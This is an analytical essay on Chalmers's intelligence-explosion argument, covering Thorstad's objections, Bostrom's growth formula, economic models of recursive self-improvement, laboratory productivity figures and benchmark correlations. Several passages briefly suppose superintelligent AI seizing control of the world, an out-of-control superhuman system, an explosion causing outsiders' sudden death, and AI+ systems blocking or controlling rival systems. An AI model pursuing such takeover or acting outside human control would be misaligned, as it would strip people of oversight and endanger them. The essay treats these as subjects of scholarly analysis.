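Chalmers expected gains to grow, if anything. He thought a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that would make the next increase much larger than 10%. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

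In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. The first is that it comes from a single moment near the birth of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can agree that gains were large then and still expect them to shrink. The second is that it conflates intelligence with design ability. Thorstad says that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but far less capable of designing a computer.

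Chalmers could talk only about design ability instead of intelligence, but Thorstad doubts that this would help. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may not have been small. This last point seems to me the most damaging to the example, because the natural way to measure a designer's ability is by the designs. On that measure, a large difference in results is a large difference in ability, so the example can't show that a small advantage in ability produces a large difference in results.

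Chalmers first proposed hill-leaping to answer the worry about local maxima. In his reply to McDermott, he also used it against shrinking gains, where it works less well. A leap saves the designer from building the intermediate systems, but someone still has to find where to leap. If designers use up the nearby places first, later leaps will need longer searches or bring smaller gains. A leap can also open up a region with many easy improvements, as the transformer did for language models. Gains would then arrive in bursts, and no single value of $f$ would describe them.

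Chalmers's remaining answer was that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an explosion. This is plausible, but it changes the conclusion. If gains halve with each generation, machines that run a million times faster reach the 21% ceiling a million times sooner, but the ceiling stays the same. The result would be a great many very fast thinkers, each slightly more intelligent than the best human. Making hardware faster also takes research of its own, and that research has been getting harder.

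In the superteacher parody, Good's form of reasoning predicts a teaching explosion, yet teachers have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. The reasoning therefore can't be enough without a further fact about how gains carry over. Chalmers thinks proportionality arguably fails even among ordinary teachers. The freedom to replace the whole system is a reason to expect a higher $f$ for machines than for pupils, but it doesn't establish whether $f$ is high enough.

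### Returns on thinking: Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The writers who took up the proportionality thesis after the symposium mostly treated it as a problem in economics.

Yudkowsky addressed this question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional thinking ability one gets by using existing ability to develop better algorithms and faster computers. He discussed evidence from the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and chess programs, and found much of it open to more than one interpretation. He proposed that each side write down the curve it believes these returns follow, so that others could check it against history. This makes Chalmers's thesis testable, though Yudkowsky left the testing to others.

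Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied a simple formula, which Thorstad discusses at length:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence}=\frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by the effort's quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort is needed for one more unit of intelligence. Chalmers's thesis combines the two, since it concerns only how much better the next system is. Bostrom's formula separates a designer's ability from the difficulty of the task, and describes growth over time rather than per generation.

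Suppose that effort rises in proportion to intelligence $I$, and that recalcitrance is proportional to $I^{\rho}$. Then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=kI^{\,1-\rho}.$$

If difficulty stays constant ($\rho=0$), intelligence grows exponentially. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence ($\rho=1$), intelligence increases by the same amount every year. If difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows, but intelligence still increases without limit. If difficulty falls as intelligence rises ($\rho=-1$), intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

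Bostrom considered the last case. In his example, as Thorstad reports it, a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 and goes to infinity at 18. Those figures fit the equation $dI/dt=kI(1+I)$, in which outside engineers contribute a constant effort equal to the system's initial effort, and $k$ is set so that the engineers alone would double its intelligence every 18 months.

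As evidence that difficulty falls, Bostrom appealed to Moore's law. He supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity about every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad replies that the effort grew. Economists estimate that the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also denies that intelligence doubles whenever hardware does. He seems to be right on both counts, and without these assumptions Bostrom's example illustrates what falling difficulty would do but gives no reason to expect it.

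### Thorstad's general case

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth predicted to follow. He thinks the claim of sustained, accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs strong evidence, and he offers several reasons to expect growth to slow.

He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first and nobody puts any back. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Artificial researchers might remember more than human ones, but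 they too would have fewer easy discoveries left to make.

This is good evidence that recalcitrance rises, but whether progress slows also depends on how fast effort grows. Each doubling of transistor counts under Moore's law took more research than the last, and chipmakers kept doubling them by hiring more researchers. Thorstad says they can't keep this up. In an intelligence explosion, though, the machines would supply the extra effort themselves, and progress would speed up if their effort grew faster than the difficulty.

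Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories and power plants also take time to build. Physical limits matter too. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers would accept that limits exist, but would ask for a reason to think they are close to human intelligence.

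Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would now be 33 million times more intelligent than in 1972. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially but performance improved at best linearly.

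The results for chess and Go are weaker than they look, because the ratings are already logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one, and 800 points means about a hundred to one. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This doesn't explain away the results in the other three fields, but it shows again how much the conclusion depends on the choice of scale.

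A larger problem is that Thorstad argues against faster growth than Chalmers needs. He calculates that a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. He treats growth like this as often too slow for an explosion. But Chalmers allows decades. A single 10% gain each year would produce a hundredfold rise in 49 years, so Chalmers could give up Bostrom's runaway growth and keep his own third premise. He does need the growth to be sustained, and Thorstad's fishing analogy threatens that, because a small loss at each generation, compounded many times, is what separates a carry-over of 98% from one of 97%.

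*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an assessment of recent criticism by philosophers, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that AI systems could credibly improve themselves enough, in a short time, to matter for safety. This is weaker than Chalmers's conclusion in that the systems need not reach AI++, but stronger in that the improvement happens quickly, whereas he allows decades. Thorstad was still making his case in October 2025, when he recorded the Into AI Safety podcast interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

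### Measuring the feedback in AI research

By then AI systems had begun to help with AI research, so economists could try to measure the feedback. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They cite Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow as an example of a mistake. Even if a machine could do all the research, each new idea might be harder to find than the last.

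Their condition uses *algorithmic efficiency*. If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Feedback sustains itself if

$$r\times u\times s>1,$$

where

- $r$ is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises for each 1% increase in research effort;
- $u$ is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capabilities rise by 1%;
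- $s$ is the percentage by which capabilities rise when efficiency rises by 1%.

Multiplying these numbers shows how a gain carries around the loop, from better algorithms to better AI to more research and back to better algorithms. The product plays much the same role as $f$ in the worked cases. But if it falls below 1, progress slows rather than stops, because the researchers keep working.

Cunningham and colleagues set $r$ at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. They define capability as the exponential of that score, which makes $s$ about 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. For scale, the model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than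 Opus 4.7.

The choice of an exponential is in a sense arbitrary. When computing power triples, the index rises by about 7 points, but its exponential rises more than a thousandfold. The choice does not affect the product $r\times u\times s$, because a scale that raises $s$ lowers $u$ by the same factor. This avoids the problem that Chalmers's proof has with rescaled measures of intelligence, since the loop starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit.

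The missing number is the actual effect of better AI on research. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Meanwhile Anthropic's own staff, in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reported working about four times as productively with AI. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

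$$4^{1/16}\approx1.09,$$

or 9% a point, which is less than the required 15%. The product is then about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't currently sustaining its own acceleration, even on a survey figure that they consider very likely too high.

A loop of this strength could still produce large gains. If staff and chips stay fixed, efficiency starts out tripling each year, and the same research effort always adds the same amount of efficiency, then with a product of 0.56 efficiency would rise a hundredfold in about 13 years. It would take about four years if the tripling continued. On the figures above, a hundredfold rise would add 30 points to the index, nearly twice the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. It is unclear whether 30 points would amount to AI++, because nobody has placed humans and mice on the index.

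The result also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. For pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency for the largest models grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a factor of 3. For the whole development process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5 and Ho (2026) estimates 10. The table shows the condition recalculated for each estimate, with research effort still growing by a factor of three a year.

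| Growth in efficiency per year | $r$ | Research gain needed per index point | Product at the estimated 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

In the last row, the loop sustains itself. This result may not mean much, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower $r$, and because the 9% comes from a generous survey. But the answer changes within the range of published estimates, so I wouldn't put much weight on the conclusion that the feedback is too weak.

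The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely helping to helping a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, and note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Returns are rising for now, but Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies here too, since a few years of rising returns don't show what happens over fifty generations.

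One reason for caution is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI improves only one. Even if that stage came to need no computing power, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve uses most of the computing power. They also list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of it, but their results were inconclusive.

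Better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, creating another loop. The model includes this loop, but Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calculation because it works more slowly. It could produce an acceleration even if Chalmers's thesis were false, since a company with more chips can train a better model without better designers.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the direct evidence of a speed-up comes from the companies that build and sell AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues collect the main figures, but none measures quite what Chalmers claims.

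Anthropic's fourfold gain is its employees' own estimate of how much more they get done. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs Cunningham, surveyed technical workers in 2026 and got answers between 1.4 and 2 times. In the calculation above, a twofold gain works out to 4% per index point and lowers the product to 0.28. People judge such gains poorly. In a controlled trial METR ran in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. Both surveys also concern people who use AI as a tool, whereas the proportionality thesis concerns what a system can design compared with what its less intelligent predecessor could.

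Anthropic also reports that the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That number could rise because the code is longer or because engineers now write things that weren't worth writing before. OpenAI's figure bears even less directly on the thesis. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This reflects how much OpenAI spends on AI labour, and presumably that it thinks the spending worthwhile, but not what the spending produces.

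The closest match is Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers in choosing what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In this comparison, the more capable model is better at part of the job of designing AI. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and choosing well between options is only part of research. On other parts of research, according to system cards, the documents that developers release with new models, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem but often fail at complicated debugging.

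Even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't give the value of $f$. Finding it requires measuring how much each improvement in the designer improves the next design. Cunningham and colleagues call for a similar measurement, a randomised trial of how much research productivity rises with each additional unit of capability. If the laboratories repeated the trial for several generations of models, the results would show directly whether the gains are shrinking.

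## The argument without a single measure of intelligence

Cunningham and colleagues describe the feedback loop in AI research without defining intelligence, because their loop starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency. Chalmers tried something similar in 2010. His main argument assumes that every system has some amount of intelligence and that one can compare the amounts. He calls this a simplifying assumption and gives a second version of the argument without it.

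### One intelligence or many

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a common factor from this pattern, *g*, for "general intelligence". Later psychologists distinguished two related factors, according to a footnote in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026). Fluid intelligence is the capacity to reason about new problems, and crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has learned.

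Chalmers notes that many researchers accept a general factor of intelligence, *g*. Others doubt it, including the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argued in 2007 that *g* is a statistical artefact. When every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the usual analysis yields a leading factor to which all of them contribute, whatever caused the correlations. A hundred unrelated abilities could produce such a factor if each test drew on many of them.

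A sceptic can also accept *g* in people and deny that it applies to machines, since abilities that go together in humans might not do so in a system built differently. Chalmers takes this doubt seriously. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman 2019), a public conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he said that all human minds occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. Correlations among human abilities are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

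### A capacity that amplifies itself

Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities, $G$ and $H$. $G$ is *self-amplifying*, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. $H$ is something we care about that rises when $G$ rises enough. In the original argument, intelligence served as both. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example of $G$ and some specific reasoning ability as an example of $H$.

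Pigliucci also criticized this part of Chalmers's talk on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), complaining that $G$ was an "unspecified quantity" that Chalmers had connected to unspecified abilities by an unspecified mathematical function. The published paper specifies the mathematics but still doesn't explain how to measure programming ability.

Chalmers represents each capacity by a *parameter*, a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. It measures the capacity if a system with more of the capacity always gets a higher number.

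- $G$ **strictly tracks** $H$ if, whenever one system has more $G$ than another, it has at least proportionately more $H$. For any systems $a$ and $b$ of the relevant type,

$$G(a)>G(b)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{H(a)}{H(b)}\ge\frac{G(a)}{G(b)}.$$

- $G$ **loosely tracks** $H$ if, however high a level of $H$ you name, some level of $G$ guarantees it. For every $y$ there is an $x$ such that

$$G(a)>x\quad\Rightarrow\quad H(a)>y.$$

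- $G'(x)$ is the highest level of $G$ among all the systems that $x$ can create.
- A system is **downstream** from $x$ if it comes from $x$ through a chain of creations in which $G$ always increases.
- $G$ is **self-amplifying relative to $x$** if $G'(x)>G(x)$, so that $x$ can create something better than itself, and if $G$ strictly tracks $G'$ in systems downstream from $x$.

Loose tracking requires that some systems above the level $x$ be possible. Otherwise $G$ would track everything, because no system could be a counterexample.

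The argument then has two premises: $G$ is self-amplifying relative to us, and $G$ loosely tracks $H$ downstream from us. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, both $G$ and $H$ will far exceed human levels.

### The proof with numbers

Let $G$ be programming ability, measured by the longest programming job a system can finish reliably, in hours of skilled human work. Suppose people score 100, the best system they can create would score 125, and the system they actually build scores 120.

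1. Call people AI₀. They can create something better than themselves, because $G'(\mathrm{AI}_0)=125$ and $G(\mathrm{AI}_0)=100$.
2. Their machine, AI₁, scores 120. Chalmers defines $\delta$ here as a ratio, $G(\mathrm{AI}_1)/G(\mathrm{AI}_0)$, so $\delta=1.2$.
3. AI₁ has 1.2 times as much programming ability as its creators. By strict tracking, its ability to create programmers is at least 1.2 times theirs, so $G'(\mathrm{AI}_1)\ge1.2\times125=150$.
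4. AI₁ can therefore create a system that scores at least $1.2\times120=144$. Absent defeaters it does so, and this system is AI₂.
5. AI₂ has 1.2 times the ability of AI₁, so $G'(\mathrm{AI}_2)\ge1.2\times150=180$. It can easily create an AI₃ that scores 172.8.
6. The same reasoning applies to every later system, so after $n$ generations the score is at least $100\times1.2^n$.

If superintelligent programming means 100 times the human score, the machines reach it in generation 26. They would reach any fixed target in a finite number of generations, so the self-amplification doesn't need to last forever.

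The second premise extends the result to $H$. How long this takes depends on how $H$ rises with $G$. The table shows four possible relationships, assuming $G$ grows by exactly 20% in each generation.

| Level of $H$ | $H$ for people | Generations until $H$ is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| $G$ | 100 | 26 |
| $\sqrt{G}$ | 10 | 51 |
| $\log_{10}G$ | 2 | 2,501 |
| $200G/(G+100)$ | 100 | Never |

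The first three cases satisfy loose tracking. In the third, $H$ eventually reaches any level, but at one generation a year it would take 2,501 years to rise a hundredfold. Chalmers's proof gives no date, so anyone who expects $H$ to explode "soon after" $G$ needs a tighter connection than loose tracking provides. Loose tracking doesn't even require $H$ to rise steadily, so $H$ could fall for the first 50 generations.

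The last row shows that Chalmers's verbal description of loose tracking can differ from the definition. He says loose tracking requires only that a large enough increase in $G$ can always produce some small increase in $H$. There, every increase in $G$ raises $H$, but $H$ never reaches 200. The description matches the definition only if "small increase" means an increase of some fixed size.

### What the proof takes for granted

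Strict tracking between $G$ and $G'$ means that the ratio $G'/G$ never falls as $G$ rises. People can create a system 1.25 times as good as themselves, so under strict tracking every later system must be able to create one at least 1.25 times as good as itself. This is the proportionality thesis applied to programming ability. Thorstad's reasons for expecting gains to shrink apply equally to it, and the second version of the argument doesn't answer them.

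The definition of $G'$ also assumes that a highest achievable value exists. Perhaps people could build systems scoring 124, 124.9, 124.99 and so on, but never one that scored 125. The proof is easy to repair by using 125 as the upper limit and having each system aim for a multiple slightly below 1.25, which it can always reach. If there were no upper limit, $G'$ would not be a number, but people could then build a superintelligent programmer directly, which would make the proof unnecessary.

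A harder problem is that what people can create depends on how much time and money they have, so $G'$ has a definite value only for a fixed budget. Strict tracking is then a claim about what each generation can do with that budget. Suppose each generation of machines needs ten times as many chips as the last to achieve the same proportional gain. Progress might continue as long as the supply of chips keeps growing, but $G$ would not be self-amplifying in the sense the proof requires.

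Replacing intelligence with programming ability doesn't remove the problem of scale, either. A parameter only has to rank systems correctly, and strict tracking could still fail on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers mentions a possible further requirement, that degrees of $G$ correspond to degrees of the capacity "in some formal or intuitive sense". This requirement is much easier to meet for programming than for general intelligence, because hours of work are a natural unit.

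(There is also a small slip in the definitions. Step 3 compares AI₁ with people, so strict tracking has to cover people as well as the systems downstream from them. Chalmers must have meant to count people as downstream from themselves.)

### Abilities that might not follow

We care about an intelligence explosion because of what it would do to particular abilities. Chalmers's examples include scientific and philosophical ability, making weapons, seizing control of the world, achieving world peace and being happy. Few of these are self-amplifying. Being happier doesn't make a person better at making happy people, or at least not proportionately better. The abilities that aren't self-amplifying will explode only if they correlate with one that is.

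Chalmers uses the term *correlation obstacle* for the possibility that other capacities we care about don't increase along with the one that is growing. Programming ability might increase greatly without any improvement in solving social problems, waging war or making peace. He thinks the correlation is more plausible for science than for happiness, and that a measure of intelligence may correlate well with calculation but less well with wisdom. The original argument faces the same problem, because even if intelligence is a single thing and explodes, other things may not increase with it.

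Chalmers has two replies. The first is that the correlations only need to hold within some type of system, not across every possible mind. If machines of one design become wiser as they become better programmers, a line of such machines would be enough. He doesn't say what the type might be, just as he doesn't say what the property φ is in the original induction.

The second is that $G$ need only loosely track $H'$, the capacity to *create* systems that have $H$. The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not have beaten him themselves. Similarly, a brilliant programmer with no wisdom or happiness of its own might be able to build something wise or happy. Chalmers says such systems could appear in the main line of descent or as offshoots from it.

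This reply is strongest where the designer can tell whether it has succeeded. Deep Blue's engineers could count wins, but nobody has a comparable test for wisdom, and a designer that can't recognise wisdom will struggle to improve it, however well it programs. The reply also depends on what the designers want. If a superintelligent programmer can create happy systems but has no interest in doing so, $H'$ has exploded but $H$ hasn't. Chalmers acknowledges this condition, and concludes only that he suspects enough capacities will correlate to make any explosion interesting.

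### Measures that people devise

*The mystery of David Chalmers* (Dennett 2012) mostly concerns consciousness, but Chalmers found in it one concrete objection to the argument. Dennett thought any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion on that measure would matter enormously. The argument might also succeed on a less anthropocentric measure. Either way, he said, Dennett had given no reason to deny any of the premises.

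The first answer works well for $H$, which is by definition something we care about. It works less well for $G$, because the proof requires a measure of whatever makes a system better at creating its successor. If our tests reward human ways of programming, a machine could gain 20% on the tests without becoming a 20% better designer, and strict tracking would fail. Dennett's objection could therefore apply to a premise after all, though he doesn't seem to have taken it that far.

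One of the commentators had already helped to devise a less anthropocentric measure. In 2007 Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg defined the *universal intelligence* of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\mu$ runs over all computable environments, $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected success in the environment on a scale from 0 to 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Success in any environment adds to the agent's score, and simpler environments count for more. No person chooses the test environments, but nobody can compute $K$ in general, so the score can only be approximated.

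The total on this measure can't exceed 1, so no system could be 100 times as intelligent as one that scored more than 0.01, and proportional gains must eventually stop. The argument could still succeed over a limited number of generations, which is all Chalmers requires, but only if humans start with a low enough score.

In his commentary, *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter wanted a better definition of universal intelligence before deciding what an intelligence explosion would be. He was more confident of an explosion in speed. According to Awret, he imagined superintelligent systems interacting in a virtual world. People inside it might enter the singularity without realising it, as a traveller can cross the edge of a black hole without noticing, and the outside world would seem to them to slow almost to a stop. People outside might miss the event because perfectly compressed information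 looks exactly like random noise.

Suppose the virtual world runs 1,000 times faster than ours. Its clocks speed up along with its inhabitants' thoughts, so nothing inside it seems unusual. But an inhabitant who looked out at our world would wait 1,000 days of their own time between sunrises. Chalmers makes the general point that there will probably be unaccelerated processes to compare with. He adds that better algorithms would probably make a qualitative difference that insiders could notice even during a speed explosion. He expects even an "inward" explosion to have effects on the outside world. An "outward" one might involve a brief period of interaction with outsiders, or their sudden death. He agrees that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process.

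Hutter's difficulty in separating speed from intelligence matters less in the second version of the argument, because the proof works for any self-amplifying capacity. If $G$ counted programming jobs finished per day, extra speed would raise it. If $G$ measured the longest job a system can finish, speed would matter only when the system had a deadline. The argument requires choosing a measure and then asking whether the capacity it measures amplifies itself. Chalmers answers Hutter by stipulating which gains count as intelligence, but this leaves the same choice open.

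The mathematician Burton Voorhees and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan raised a different difficulty, that AI+ might differ from people in kind. Voorhees discussed both cognitive and sensory intelligence and, according to Awret, explored what would follow from exponential advances in artificial senses. A machine that perceived things no human can wouldn't obviously score higher on any human scale. Chalmers mentions Voorhees's distinction without disputing it. His framework can accommodate it, since a programmer can design a machine with a sense the programmer lacks.

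In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan argued that human cognition has a specific limitation that an AI+ might transcend. As Chalmers describes it, minds may develop from prereflective to reflective, the current human stage, and then to postreflective, when their attitude to philosophical questions changes greatly. Chalmers observed that Shanahan's superintelligent beings seem to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself prefers. He joked that, by the same reasoning, AI++ will certainly be dualists. He thought such minds would more likely have philosophical insights that nobody has anticipated. Shanahan also listed among the risks a superhumanly powerful system that is out of control but cognitively unsophisticated, an extreme case of one capacity growing without the others.

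### Do the abilities of AI systems rise together?

In 2010 Chalmers called the extent of these correlations an open question. Researchers can now study part of it, because developers run many language models on the same tests and these models are good at programming, which was his example of $G$.

Language models' scores on different benchmarks rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that the leading factor accounted for 90% across five benchmarks, but only 19 models had complete data. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose study is reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% and a smaller one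 for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

A second factor in the 19-model analysis accounts for 7% of the variation. It separates school mathematics and short programming tasks from harder mathematics and graduate-level science questions. So the programming scores on this list correlate imperfectly with scores on difficult reasoning.

A common factor in models need not have the same cause as *g* in people. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a 2025 preprint, attributes the factor in models to correlations in the training data, the models' architecture, their sensitivity to prompts and how they split up text. The preprint presents this as a theorem but gives a list of contributing factors instead of a proof. Its data also illustrate another problem. All eight models got full marks on a test of crystallized intelligence, and identical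 scores can't correlate with anything.

The more important question for Chalmers's argument is why the scores rise together. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, though neither affects the other. Similarly, almost every score rises with each generation of language models because developers train them on more text, with more computing power, and on many kinds of task at once. The correlation doesn't show that other abilities would also improve if AI systems began designing their successors mainly to be better programmers.

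Still, the evidence supports Chalmers's argument a little. He needs only one type of system in which the correlations hold, and large models trained on a broad range of human writing may be such a type. But the analyses use benchmarks in mathematics, science, language and programming, and leave out wisdom, happiness and peacemaking, the cases he considered doubtful.

### What uneven ability does to the labels

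Scores on different abilities can rise together perfectly and still be very uneven. For example, three models might each be compared with people on two abilities. The made-up figures give the percentage of people each model outperforms.

| | Programming | Learning an unfamiliar job |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 5% |
| Model 2 | 95% | 15% |
| Model 3 | 99.9% | 30% |

The better a model is at programming, the better it is at learning a job. But Model 3, which outperforms nearly every programmer, is worse than the average person at learning a job. Whether it counts as AI in Chalmers's sense depends on how much weight each ability gets.

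If one superhuman ability were enough to make a system AI+, a pocket calculator would be AI+. If a system had to match the average person at everything to count as AI, the first AI might already program far better than any human, and an explosion in programming could begin before any AI existed. The three premises assume that systems pass through AI, AI+ and AI++ in order. The second version of the argument avoids this assumption by dropping the labels. It depends only on whether people can create something with more $G$ than they have, and whether $G$ amplifies itself.

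It is doubtful that programming ability amplifies itself alone, because designing a better AI also takes judgement about which experiments to run. Suppose that the best system a designer can create scores

$$125\sqrt{\frac{P}{100}\times\frac{J}{100}},$$

where $P$ is the designer's programming score, $J$ is its score for research judgement, and people score 100 on both. If judgement stays at 100, successive machines score 125, 139.8, 147.8 and 152.0 at programming, and no machine ever reaches 156.25. If judgement rises in step with programming, each machine is 25% better than the last, and programming ability passes 100 times the human level in generation 21.

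Chalmers allows for the second case by saying that $G$ and $H$ can be *jointly* self-amplifying, with high levels of both leading to higher levels of each. Anthropic's comparison of its models with human researchers suggests that the models' research judgement is improving along with their programming. Complicated debugging would be the kind of weakness that holds the other abilities back.

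## What could prevent an intelligence explosion, and how to make one go well

Even if gains carry over well enough from one generation to the next, and the abilities people care about rise together, an intelligence explosion happens only if somebody uses the capacity to start one. Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", where manifestation means using a capacity. He was inclined to think that the most serious obstacles lie in manifestation, where defeaters can keep a capacity from being used.

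### Disasters, shortages and changes of mind

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. A situational defeater is an unfavourable circumstance, such as a disaster or a shortage. A motivational defeater is a lack of desire to build more intelligent systems, or a desire to prevent their creation. Either kind could intervene before people build AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

Chalmers's examples of disasters are a global war and "gray goo", an accident with nanotechnology. He could not rule out that one of these would end technological progress, or that artificial systems would cause such a disaster. McDermott worried about environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war, and thought these deserved more attention than the singularity. Chalmers replied that one topic can be more important than another without making the other unimportant. If there is even a 1% chance of a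 singularity in the next century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which still leaves millions to think about the environment. But McDermott's catastrophe would also be a situational defeater, so anyone estimating the chance of an explosion has to take it into account.

Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature stop because energy or some other resource is limited. He thought that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that such systems would find new ones. He expected much the same of money. Heylighen thought a shortage of values would slow an explosion until it levelled off. According to Chalmers, Heylighen's only reason was that values need a rich environment, so the worry doesn't apply to an AI that has one.

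Motivational defeaters can come from people or machines. As the event draws nearer, most people may turn against creating AI, or governments may use legal, financial or military means to stop it. An AI+ might not want successors, either because its designers made it that way or because it concludes that successors would be against its interests. It might also stop others from building them.

Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the more likely kind, but he gives no separate argument for this. He seems to reach this view partly by elimination, since he expects there to be enough resources and treats disasters as possible without giving any reason to expect one. Motives, on the other hand, could fail in many ways and at every stage. Still, he thinks it far from obvious that there will be any defeater.

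Disinclination could prevent an intelligence explosion only if it were nearly universal. Suppose that each group able to build AI+ has a 90% chance of deciding against it, and that the groups decide independently. With ten groups, the chance that all of them abstain is about 35%. With fifty, it is about one in 200. As technology spreads and more groups can build AI+, disinclination becomes a weaker barrier, and only active prevention can work.

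A believer in the singularity could make a similar point about machines, since a single AI+ that greatly valued creating a better one would be enough. Chalmers agrees that this may well be right if such a system is the first AI+. If it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be able to control it and could block the path to AI++.

### The discussion at West Point

Chalmers discussed these questions with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point. Someone asked whether the military or another branch of government might try to prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks of an explosion. The consensus was that they would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. Chalmers added that an arms race might begin once governments recognized the stakes. An American AI+ would pose risks to the US government, but the government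 would consider a Chinese one far more dangerous.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) reasoned similarly in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He expected that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an economic and political opportunity and would not follow. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, argued that humanity should not build strong AI unless its makers can show that it is reliably stable and obedient. But he also thought that the pressure of arms races would be hard to resist, and that the historical record gives little reason to count on restraint.

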